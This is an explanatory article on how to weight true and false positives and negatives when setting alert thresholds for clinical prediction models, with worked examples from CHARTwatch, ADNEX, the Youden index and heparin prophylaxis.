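# How to weight true and false positives and negatives when a clinical prediction model prompts people to act

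## What are the four outcomes, and what does it mean to weight them?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Doctors use these models to judge whether a tumour is malignant, to catch sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) early, and to spot hospital patients who are about to get much worse. The estimate is called the predicted risk and is a number from 0 to 1. Hospitals often set a threshold, *t*, and the software prompts someone to act when a patient's predicted risk reaches it.

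No model separates the sick from the well perfectly, so at any threshold *t* some alerts concern patients who would have been fine, and some patients who needed help get no alert. Lowering *t* means fewer missed patients but more needless alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Whoever sets *t* is therefore judging how much a needless alert matters compared with a missed patient, even if they only copied the number from another hospital.

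### From a patient's record to an outcome

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is a well-documented example of the whole chain from patient data to alert. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it runs on a 78-bed general medicine ward. Every hour, a script pulls the list of current patients from the hospital's databases, along with their age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. It then cleans the data, which can contain errors such as a body temperature of 6,932 °C found in the historical records. A statistical model scores each patient's risk of deterioration, which the developers defined as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Two cut-offs divide the scores into low, medium and high risk. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the system sends a message to the phones carried by the ward's doctors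 and the charge nurse, who runs the shift.

After an alert, the hospital's pathway for high-risk patients calls for vital signs every four hours, which a doctor has to order and a nurse has to take. In the first months this happened after about 65% of alerts in an average week, and by early 2022 after about 74%. The patient then recovers, goes to intensive care or dies, and the extra attention may or may not have affected the outcome.

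The University of Toronto (2024) reported 26% fewer unanticipated deaths on the ward after CHARTwatch was introduced, based on a before-and-after comparison. The evaluators compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to units without the alerts, according to the scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. Wards were not randomly assigned, so other changes on the ward may account for part of the fall.

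Randomized trials of other systems have had mixed results. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at an American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and intensive care transfer, but sending them to the nurse manager did not improve outcomes. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a later trial across 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients died in units with an early warning system, compared with 0.95% in units without one. An accurate alert helps a patient only if it changes their care, so any value given to a "correct alert" has to include what people do in response.

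### The four outcomes

A patient who has or develops the condition is a case, and any other patient is a non-case. The model may or may not issue an alert for either, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Case | Non-case |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** (predicted risk at or above *t*) | True positive | False positive |
| **No alert** (predicted risk below *t*) | False negative | True negative |

In an invented example, a hospital runs a deterioration model on 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom deteriorate. The staff are considering three thresholds.

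| Threshold | Alerts | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 790 |
| 10% | 110 | 33 | 77 | 17 | 873 |
| 20% | 45 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 927 |

The numbers are made up but plausible. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on the ward or was transferred from it to intensive care. The best score, a machine-learning model called eCART, flagged 20.3% of stays at its lower threshold and caught 83.8% of these deteriorations. At its higher threshold, it flagged 12.9% of stays and caught 76.1% of the deteriorations.

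Several standard measures come from such a table. Prevalence is the share of patients who are cases, here 5%. At the 10% threshold, sensitivity, the share of cases that get an alert, is 33 of 50, or 66%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that get no alert, is 873 of 950, or 92%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are for cases, is 33 of 110, or 30%.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that sensitivity starts from the outcome, which nobody knows when the alert arrives, whereas positive predictive value starts from the alert. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is the positive predictive value. That value also depends heavily on prevalence. If the invented model were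 used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 7 of its 87 alerts would be true, or 8% instead of 30%. Positive predictive value can also be lower than planned in real deployments. CHARTwatch's clinicians had recommended two false alerts for each true one, but in use 27% of the patient stays with an alert were true positives, or about 2.7 false positives for each true one.

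A model is well calibrated if, among patients whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 turn out to be cases. The invented model is reasonably well calibrated. Of the 90 patients with predicted risks between 5% and 10%, 7 (8%) deteriorate; of the 65 between 10% and 20%, 11 (17%) do. Real models can be less accurate. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and when Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, they found 23% more malignancies than its predicted risks added up to. If a model underestimates risk like this, a doctor who applies a 10% threshold to its predictions is acting at a true risk somewhat above 10%.

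The four labels depend on counting rules. For example, a patient whose alert comes after deterioration has begun is arguably a true positive and arguably a false negative. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, an evaluation of hospital alerts, puts such patients in a fifth category. Treatment also complicates the labels. In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe that if staff respond to an alert and prevent the deterioration, the record will show an alert and no event, which looks like a false positive. They call this problem unsolved. The invented counts don't account for either difficulty.

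### Why the counts do not settle the threshold

The 5% threshold misses the fewest cases, while the 20% threshold produces the fewest false alerts, and almost half of its alerts are true. The hospital can't choose among the three thresholds from the table alone, because the table doesn't show how to weigh missed cases against false alerts.

Two popular statistical rules for choosing a threshold give opposite answers here. The first is to maximize accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly. Accuracy is 83.0% at the 5% threshold, 90.6% at 10% and 94.9% at 20%, so this rule selects the 20% threshold. But a hospital that never sent an alert would be right about 950 patients in 1,000, or 95.0%, which is higher than at any of the three thresholds. The second rule is to maximize the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0.63, 0.58 and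 0.42 at the same three thresholds, so this rule selects the 5% threshold.

The rules disagree because each has a set of values built in. Maximizing accuracy treats a false positive as being as bad as a false negative, which "is rarely appropriate", according to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019). The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. On the invented ward, a point of sensitivity is half a patient and a point of specificity is nine and a half, so the index treats one missed case as equal to 19 false alerts. That ratio comes from the number of sick patients on the ward and not from anything about their care, though it might be sensible. Cutting at 50% is no better founded. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes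 it as a convention that is well motivated when the two kinds of treatment error do equal damage and the prediction model is correctly specified.

The alternative is to state the values openly. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and a cost is just a negative utility: a cost of 5 is a utility of −5. To weight the four outcomes is to give each one a utility on a common scale, which might be years of healthy life, the chance of avoiding death or serious harm, or money. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, combines them into an expected utility per patient:

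$$EU = P(TP)\,U_{TP} + P(FP)\,U_{FP} + P(TN)\,U_{TN} + P(FN)\,U_{FN}$$

Each *P* is the share of patients in that cell of the table (0.033 for true positives at the 10% threshold), and each *U* is the utility weight of that outcome.

Only two differences between the four weights matter when choosing a threshold. Moving *t* does not change which 50 people are cases, and lowering it turns some false negatives into true positives. Each such change gains the utility of a true positive minus that of a false negative, which is the benefit of acting on a case, *B*. Each new alert for a non-case loses the utility of a true negative minus that of a false positive, which is the harm of acting on a non-case, *H*. The ratio *H*/*B* is the exchange rate, the fraction of one true positive's benefit that one false positive cancels out.

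Wynants and colleagues give an example for ADNEX in which a positive result leads to surgery. They estimate that 95% of women with a false negative die or suffer severe illness, because diagnosis comes late and the wrong kind of surgeon may operate. Their estimate for a true positive is 15%, because some women do badly despite early detection and the treatment itself does harm. For a false positive it is 5%, from complications of removing a benign tumour, and for a true negative it is zero. So *B* is 95 − 15 = 80, *H* is 5 − 0 = 5, and the exchange rate is 1/16. Readers could dispute any of these estimates, but they would be disputing a specific figure.

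With an exchange rate in hand, the invented ward has an answer. Going from the 20% threshold down to 10% finds 11 more cases and adds 54 false alerts, about 5 for each case. Going on from 10% to 5% finds another 7 cases and adds 83 false alerts, about 12 for each case. If a false alert cancels one fiftieth of a true positive, those 83 cancel fewer than 2 and the lowest threshold is the best of the three. At one tenth they cancel 8.3, more than the 7 gained, so the hospital should stop at 10%. At one half even the first step down is a bad bargain, and 20% wins. The counts are the same each time. (Discounting false positives in this way and subtracting them from true positives is the idea behind net benefit, a common measure of a model's worth; and for a calibrated model a short formula leads from the exchange rate to the best threshold.)

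At the 10% threshold, the ward sees an average of 2.3 false alerts for each true one. The extra alerts from a lower threshold would have a much higher ratio of false to true, so the average can mislead a manager who is deciding whether to lower it.

### What happens after a false positive

A "false positive" means that an alert went off for a non-case, regardless of what anyone then did. On the invented ward, the 10% threshold produces 77 false positives. If the alert prompts a nurse to glance at the chart, the harm is 77 brief chart checks. If it leads to a blood test, 77 people have blood drawn, and some of them will get an abnormal result that needs follow-up.

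Prescribing antibiotics is a bigger step. *Adherence to stewardship recommendations for antibiotic discontinuation reduces antibiotic-associated adverse drug events* (Mulligan, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) studied 253 hospital patients who were on antibiotics but, in a specialist's view, probably had no bacterial infection. The study didn't involve a prediction model, but these patients were in the same position as someone whose false positive for infection led straight to a prescription. The treating teams stopped the antibiotics within 48 hours for 114 patients and continued them for 139. Reviewers later found 9 adverse drug events among the patients who stopped and 34 among those who continued. The difference is somewhat uncertain because the teams chose whose antibiotics to stop and the reviewers knew which patients had stopped. But the rate among those who continued is similar to the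 20% in a 2017 study by Tamma and colleagues, which, according to Anderson's summary, found 56 adverse drug events in 287 unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

Surgery is at the far end, where Wynants and colleagues' figure of 5 represents injuries including blood clots, bowel obstruction and heart attacks.

The benefit *B* also depends on the action. Checking a deteriorating patient's chart helps only if it leads to further action, while the right antibiotic may itself save the patient. One model may therefore need several sets of weights, with *B* and *H* set separately for each action. Wynants and colleagues expect a higher threshold for invasive surgery than for an MRI scan. Some scoring systems already tie different responses to different scores. The National Early Warning Score 2, which the UK's Royal College of Physicians recommends, combines a patient's vital signs into a total between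 0 and 20. At 7 or more, according to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a senior clinician must review the patient urgently.

In CHARTwatch, a single high-risk label can prompt several actions. It sets off the phone alert, and it also goes into a twice-daily email that charge nurses use to assign staff and a daily email to the palliative care team. A false positive in the charge nurses' email may mean that an experienced nurse looks after someone who did not need one. In the palliative care email, it may start a conversation about a palliative consultation for a patient who was going to recover.

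Yan and colleagues, who deploy models at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, show how the action an alert prompts can change the choice of threshold. Their hypothetical model predicts death, and an alert may lead to a palliative care consultation. If specialists are scarce and each alert recommends a consultation, the team might set the threshold at 0.586. Over ten months, that gives 72 alerts, 39 of them true, and misses 166 cases. If the patient's own doctors first check whether a consultation makes sense, a false positive leads only to a short review by people who know the patient, so the team might accept a threshold of 0.192. That gives 494 alerts, 154 of them true, and misses 51 cases.

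Even once the action is fixed, the weights are hard to write down, partly because people disagree about them. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries, asked at what risk of cancer a woman with an ovarian tumour should have advanced rather than conservative surgery, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one that finds a cancer, while a surgeon who uses the 40% threshold accepts up to 1.5. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors and patients tend to value the outcomes differently.

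Clinicians may also not respond to an alert. In the case of CHARTwatch, at least a quarter of alerts were not followed by the prescribed measurements. The choice of weights can be part of the reason. A low threshold that seems right given the weights produces more false alerts, and users lose trust in a system that produces too many. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of the field, discusses this problem as alarm fatigue.

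Staff time is also limited. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, a false positive delays treatment for someone who does need it, so the harm it does depends on how busy the service is. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) calls thresholds that ignore such conditions "prediction-based". The label covers even a threshold derived from carefully chosen weights, if the derivation ignored how many alerts the staff can handle or how often they comply.

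## How do the weights determine the threshold?

One patient is enough to derive the threshold. Say that her probability of deteriorating is *p*, that an alert always leads to action, and that the ward has the staff for it. If the staff act, she turns out to be a true positive with probability *p* and a false positive with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected utility of acting is

$$p\,U_{TP} + (1-p)\,U_{FP}$$

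If they leave her alone, she turns out to be a false negative or a true negative, with the same two probabilities:

$$p\,U_{FN} + (1-p)\,U_{TN}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain from acting, in which the four utilities appear only as the benefit *B* and the harm *H*:

$$pB - (1-p)H$$

Acting is worthwhile when this is at least zero, which means *pB* ≥ (1 − *p*)*H*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *H*) ≥ *H*, so the threshold is

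$$t = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, *t* is 1/10. In other words, someone willing to treat nine healthy people for each patient correctly treated has a threshold of 10% (Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021, *Tailored Bayes*). The odds at the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*), equal the exchange rate *H*/*B*, so either one determines the other. Exchange rates of 1/19, 1/9 and 1/4 correspond to thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%.

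The average gain from acting also equals (*B* + *H*)(*p* − *t*). It is zero for a patient exactly at the threshold, and acting gains or loses more the further her risk is above or below it. With *B* at 9 and *H* at 1, the threshold is 10%, so acting gains 0.2 for a patient with a 12% risk, gains 3 for one with a 40% risk, and loses 0.5 for one with a 5% risk.

### Pauker and Kassirer

The rule comes from two papers by the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, both in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first, "Therapeutic decision making: a cost-benefit analysis", appeared in 1975. Expected utility was an old idea by then, but doctors had no simple way to apply it to a patient who might or might not be ill. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the model's assumptions. The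 patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to decide while still unsure of the diagnosis. Treating a healthy patient does a finite amount of harm. Treating a sick one does the same harm but also brings a benefit, so *B* has to be the benefit left after subtracting that harm.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a third option, testing first, and derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and follow the result.

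An invented example shows how far the threshold for testing can be from the threshold for treating. Suppose that *B* is still 9 and *H* is still 1, and that a test catches 90% of cases, clears 90% of non-cases and has a burden of 0.05 on the same scale. Testing and then treating the positives gains 0.9 × 9 × *p* from cases, and loses 0.1 × (1 − *p*) from non-cases and 0.05 from the test itself. The net gain is positive once *p* passes 1.8%. Treating without testing does better than testing first only once *p* passes 47%. A hospital whose alert prompts a low-burden blood test could therefore reasonably set the threshold far below 10%, and one whose alert prompts treatment should consider whether to test first.

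### From four numbers to one

Since only *B* and *H* enter the formula, many different sets of four utilities give the same threshold. Adding 10 to both outcomes for cases does not change *B*, and multiplying all four utilities by 100 changes only the unit. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that analysts can turn utilities into costs by flipping the sign, and that they often assign costs only to mistakes. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, reducing the cost of a true positive from 15 to 0 and that of a false negative from 95 to 80 would not change any decision.

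An analyst can safely assign costs only to errors if the cost of the correct result is first subtracted from each one: true positive from false negative, and true negative from false positive. Using the raw error costs for ADNEX, 5 for a false positive and 95 for a false negative, would give a threshold of 5/100, or 5%, whereas the full formula gives 5.9%. The difference is small because treatment helps so much. If early treatment were much less effective and true positives had a cost of 75, *B* would fall to 20 and the threshold would rise to 20%, but the raw error costs would still give 5%.

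Lee and Wu (2016) conclude in *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* that, for a well-calibrated model, an analysis based on four utilities is exactly the same as one based on a single threshold, so a panel of experts can skip the utilities and choose the threshold directly. However, the threshold doesn't show how much is at stake. A *B* of 80 with an *H* of 5 has the same threshold as a *B* of 0.8 with an *H* of 0.05, although the first decision has a hundred times more at stake. A hospital would want to know the size of the stakes when deciding whether an alert is worth its running costs.

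Prevalence isn't in the formula either. If the model is calibrated, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a 10% chance of being a case however sick the other patients on the ward are, and the choice about her depends on that 10% alone. Lee and Wu suppose that correctly diagnosing breast cancer is worth 50 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. The threshold is then 1/51, about 2%, in both community screening and a specialist clinic, although far more women in the clinic will be above it. Using the same threshold in both settings requires the model to be calibrated in both, and a model that is calibrated in the clinic may well not be in the community.

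### Three exchange rates on the invented ward

On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the 5% threshold produces 40 true positives and 160 false positives, the 10% threshold produces 33 and 77, and the 20% threshold produces 22 and 23. Multiplying the false positives by the exchange rate and subtracting the result from the true positives gives each threshold's worth in true positives.

| Threshold | Exchange rate 1/19 | Exchange rate 1/9 | Exchange rate 1/4 |
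|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **31.6** | 22.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 28.9 | **24.4** | 13.8 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 19.4 | **16.3** |

The best threshold moves from 5% to 10% to 20% as false alerts become more costly, just as the formula says it should. Divided by the 1,000 patients, these figures are net benefits. The 24.4 is a net benefit of 0.024, meaning that the alerts are worth as much as finding 24 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts at all. (A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, for people who can't agree on one.)

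At an exchange rate of 1/4, the 160 false alerts at the 5% threshold cancel all 40 true ones, and the hospital would do as well without the model. But if the right rate is 1/9, a hospital that chooses the 5% threshold gives up only 2.2 of the 24.4 net true positives. The extra patients it acts on have risks between 5% and 10%, close enough to the correct threshold that acting on them does little good or harm on average. So the weights don't have to be precise, but an error of a factor of four or five can lose most of the model's benefit.

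### ADNEX with its costs filled in

For ADNEX, the formula gives 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Wynants and colleagues compare this with several other thresholds on data in which 41% of the tumours were malignant. The table below gives their sensitivities and specificities. The other columns are calculated from these for 1,000 women with the same rate of malignancy, assuming that every positive result leads to surgery and that each needless operation offsets 1/16 of the benefit of detecting one cancer.

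| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Needless operations | Worth in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 387 |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 12 | 177 | 387 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 29 | 118 | 374 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 355 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 | 336 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 | 308 |

Sensitivity and specificity don't show how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate unnecessarily. On those columns alone, the 31% threshold, which misclassifies the fewest women, and the 41% threshold, which is the prevalence, both look like sensible compromises. Moving from 6% to 31% spares about 140 women an operation but misses 41 more cancers. That is roughly 3.5 operations avoided for each cancer missed, whereas the stated weights treat one missed cancer as equal to 16 operations. With these weights, operating on all 1,000 women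 without a model would be worth 373 on the same scale, which is better than using ADNEX at 31%.

Wynants and colleagues present their costs as estimates. Changing one cost at a time shows how much the threshold depends on each.

| Change | *B* | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 5 | 5.9% |
| False positive costs 2.5 instead of 5 | 80 | 2.5 | 3.0% |
| False positive costs 10 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% |
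| True positive costs 7.5 instead of 15 | 87.5 | 5 | 5.4% |
| True positive costs 30 | 65 | 5 | 7.1% |
| False negative costs 47.5 instead of 95 | 32.5 | 5 | 13.3% |
| False negative costs 100 | 85 | 5 | 5.6% |
| True negative costs 1 instead of 0 | 80 | 4 | 4.8% |

Because *H* is so much smaller than *B*, doubling it nearly doubles the threshold, so the complication rate of an unnecessary operation is the most useful figure to estimate accurately. No single change in the table brings the threshold close to 31%. With *B* at 80, a 31% threshold would require surgery to kill or seriously harm about 36 in 100 women with benign tumours.

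Researchers mostly test ADNEX at 10%. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a meta-analysis of 47 studies, pooled its results at that threshold, which corresponds to an exchange rate of 1/9. Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, recommend ADNEX at 10% as the new standard for deciding which premenopausal women British hospitals should send to a cancer centre. In their study, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 89.1% and a specificity of 75.1%, compared with 42.6% and 96.5% for the score that hospitals use now.

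Cancer prevalence was 5.7%, so among 1,000 such women ADNEX would detect about 27 more cancers than the current score and wrongly flag about 200 more women, or 7.6 for each extra cancer. At an exchange rate of 1/9 the change is worthwhile, but the net gain is equivalent to detecting only about 4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At 1/16 the net gain is about 14. A false positive here means a referral, and for some women an operation. Sundar and colleagues point out that the trade-off is different for premenopausal women, who may lose fertility or ovarian function, so the value of *H* needs more justification than it would seem to from the sensitivity figures alone.

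### When the condition is the event that treatment should prevent

ADNEX estimates the probability that a woman already has ovarian cancer, whereas a deterioration model predicts an event that hasn't happened yet and that staff hope to prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that when the event is still to come, analysts can count the same risk twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities.

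Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and might have another. Anticoagulant drugs make a second clot less likely but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug halves the risk of a clot and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients, and that a bleed is as bad as a clot. A case is someone who will have a clot without treatment. Treating a case prevents 0.5 clots and causes 0.02 bleeds on average, so *B* is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Treating a non-case prevents no clots and causes 0.02 bleeds on average, so *H* is 0.02. The threshold is *H*/(*H* + *B*) = 0.02/0.50, or 4%.

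For a model that predicts an event, *B* should be the benefit of acting for a patient who would certainly have that event if nobody acted. Suppose the analyst instead scales the benefit down to a fifth because only 20% of patients like this have another clot. The threshold rises to 20%, and the analyst would withhold the drug from people it would help. The model's prediction already accounts for the chance of a clot, so the analyst has discounted the benefit twice.

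Djulbegovic and colleagues also allow for patients who mind one outcome more than the other. In their version, a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot has twice the threshold, 8% instead of 4%.

### Weights hidden in statistical rules

The formula also works in reverse, so from any threshold we can calculate the ratio of *B* to *H* that would make it the right choice. Maximizing accuracy sets *B* equal to *H*, which puts the threshold at 50% for a calibrated model.

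The Youden index takes a little more algebra. Write π for the prevalence, and TP and FP for the shares of all patients who are true and false positives. Sensitivity is then TP/π, and specificity is 1 − FP/(1 − π), so the index is

$$J = \frac{TP}{\pi} - \frac{FP}{1-\pi}$$

Multiplying by π doesn't change which threshold comes out on top, and it gives

$$\pi J = TP - \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,FP$$

This is net benefit with an exchange rate of π/(1 − π), which corresponds to a threshold of π. Maximizing the Youden index on a calibrated model therefore means acting on everyone whose risk is at or above average. On the invented ward, where the prevalence is 5%, the exchange rate is 1/19, so the 5% threshold is best by both the index and the 1/19 column of the table above.

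Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives the same result differently and objects to its implications. At a prevalence of 25%, the index gives one missed case the same weight as three false positives. At 75% the ratio is reversed, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so the index would weight a missed cancer differently in each sex, but Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who would do so. Youden wrote that the index assumes the two errors are equally undesirable, and Smits shows that this holds only when exactly half the patients are cases.

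Smits objects to using the index by default but doesn't reject it outright. Screening programmes usually deal with rare conditions, and a positive result often leads only to a doctor's appointment, so a rule that favours sensitivity when prevalence is low can be reasonable. The index remains in use. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a 2025 tutorial, explains how to calculate it and also states that deciding which error matters more is a clinical judgement.

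Advice can imply weights for false positives and false negatives even when nobody has chosen a threshold. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights implied by AI chatbots' advice about going to an emergency department. They asked each model for the probability that a patient in a written case needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. They then found the threshold that best explained the advice, given the probabilities, and converted it into a ratio of the two weights. Across 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and changing only how much a model reasoned could shift them.

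Yamin and colleagues studied this question because an earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognized only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital. They couldn't test the service, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital was about 1.5 times the service's. Weights probably explain much of the problem, but not all of it, because even at the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed.

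### When the predicted risks are wrong

Accuracy should peak at a threshold of 50% if a model is calibrated, but for ADNEX it peaked at 31%. Underestimated risks may explain this. In the table of thresholds, raising the threshold from 41% to 50% misses 28 more cancers and spares 12 women without cancer an operation, so about 70% of the roughly 40 women with predicted risks in that range had cancer. These counts come from rounded percentages and would differ somewhat in another sample, but the model seems to have underestimated risk in this range by a wide margin. A surgeon who wanted to operate at a true risk of 50% would have needed a threshold well below a predicted risk of 50%.

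Miscalibration therefore changes the weights without anyone deciding to. Suppose the invented ward uses an exchange rate of 1/9 and a threshold of 10%, but a software update halves every predicted risk. The model still ranks patients in the same order, but a patient now needs a true risk of 20% to set off an alert. The ward gets the same 45 alerts that a 20% threshold gave before the update, and their worth is 19.4 instead of 24.4. It is acting as if its exchange rate were 1/4. If the update had doubled the risks instead, the ward would be acting at a true risk of 5%, and the worth would be 22.2.

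Larger errors can make a model harmful to use. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites a study by Collins and Altman of the Framingham score, which estimates a person's 10-year risk of heart disease. The score overestimated British patients' risk so much that using it was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above.

If a hospital knows whether its model overestimates or underestimates risk, it can correct the predictions or move the cut-off. Yamin and colleagues suggest moving the cut-off for language models, which ranked emergencies above other cases very well but mostly gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Clinicians state how heavily to weight a false negative relative to a false positive and review a modest sample of local cases. The hospital then uses the cut-off that gives the lowest weighted total of errors on that sample. This cut-off may look odd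 compared with the formula's, but it applies the intended weights as long as the relation between predicted and true risk stays the same.

Karapanagiotis and colleagues deal with the problem earlier, while building the model. They first choose *t* from the weights, then fit the model so that patients with risks near *t* count most, because errors near the threshold can change decisions. If the threshold is 10%, mistaking a risk of 8% for 12% changes what happens to the patient, but mistaking 60% for 80% does not. In their applications to breast cancer and heart surgery, this method led to better treatment decisions than standard fitting.

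Choosing a cut-off is harder when the predictions are probably off but nobody knows in which direction. Rothblum and Yona choose the cut-off that minimizes the worst possible loss. With a threshold of 5% and a model whose predictions may be wrong by up to 8 percentage points, a patient with a predicted risk of 4% could have a true risk from 0 to 12%. The gain from acting is proportional to the true risk minus the threshold (*p* − *t*), so acting could lose up to 5 units, while not acting could forgo a gain of up to 7. The cautious choice is therefore to act. At a predicted risk of 2%, the true risk lies between 0 and 10%, so the possible loss and gain are both 5, and 2% is the new cut-off.

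Under their general rule, if the possible error α is larger than *t* but smaller than 2*t*, the cut-off is 2*t* − α. If α is 2*t* or more, they would act on everyone. If α is smaller than *t*, they leave the threshold unchanged (unless *t* is close to 100%, where the same argument applies in reverse). A ward with a 10% threshold and predictions accurate to within 5 percentage points therefore has no reason to adjust for errors of unknown direction.

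Rothblum and Yona tested a related version, based on the average error, on 2,159 patients with brain injuries. A model fitted to all the patients was poorly calibrated for those who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds it did them more harm than having no model. The adjusted cut-offs removed nearly all of that harm. But when the researchers had plenty of data to fit the model and still assumed a large error, the adjustment made decisions worse, and the version based on the largest possible error often did too.

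## Where do the numbers come from?

The threshold formula needs values for *B* and *H*, and the threshold can change a great deal depending on how those values are obtained. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to set these values when deciding which hospital patients should get heparin injections to prevent blood clots in the veins. Heparin can cause serious bleeding, so guidelines recommend it only for patients at high risk of a clot, but they don't specify what probability counts as high. The study used the records of 47,889 patients and a survey of 214 doctors at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals.

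| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients at or above it | Expected clots and major bleeds per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life, ignoring money | 0.3% | 100% | 15.1 |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% | 15.7 |
| Years of healthy life, at $100,000 each | 1.0% | 30% | 15.9 |
| What doctors prescribed | 1.25% | 26% | 16.0 |
| Padua score | 1.5% | 19% | 16.3 |
| What doctors said | 5.4% | 3% | 17.4 |

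The last column assumes that doctors follow the threshold but withhold heparin from patients at high risk of bleeding. If nobody got heparin, the figure would be 17.8.

The Youden index and the Padua score, a points system for clot risk, don't use any estimate of benefit or harm, so it is partly luck that their thresholds fall near the middle of the table. Such rules are still common. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* offers hospitals a threshold of 0.32 from the Youden index and another of 0.85 for high specificity. If the model is calibrated, a hospital that picks 0.85 is in effect treating the harm of one false alert as equal to the benefit of more than five true positives. Other designers simply choose their weights, as the organizers of a sepsis prediction competition did.

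### Rates of death and complications

The simplest way to estimate the weights is to count serious events. An analyst estimates how often acting prevents death or serious harm in a case and how often acting causes it, which gives *B* and *H* in events per patient. The ADNEX weights of 95, 15, 5 and 0 were estimates of this kind.

Mittman and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for heparin. Giving it to all 40,106 patients who were not at high risk of bleeding would cause about 63 extra major bleeds, or 0.00157 per patient. Heparin prevents 46% of clots. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, *H* is 0.00157 and *H* + *B* is 0.46, so the threshold is 0.34%. This is close to the lowest predicted risk among these patients.

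This method fails when the events differ in seriousness. Mittman and colleagues treat clots and bleeds as equally harmful because similar proportions of patients die from each within three months, but they accept that some doctors would weight them differently. If a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the threshold doubles to 0.68%. Counting events also leaves out lesser burdens, such as five days of injections for people who would not have had a clot.

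### Quality-adjusted life-years

Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a number for their quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Two years at a quality of 0.5 make one QALY. QALYs put death, a long illness and a painful injection on the same scale, but the analyst has to estimate the probability, duration and quality of every outcome.

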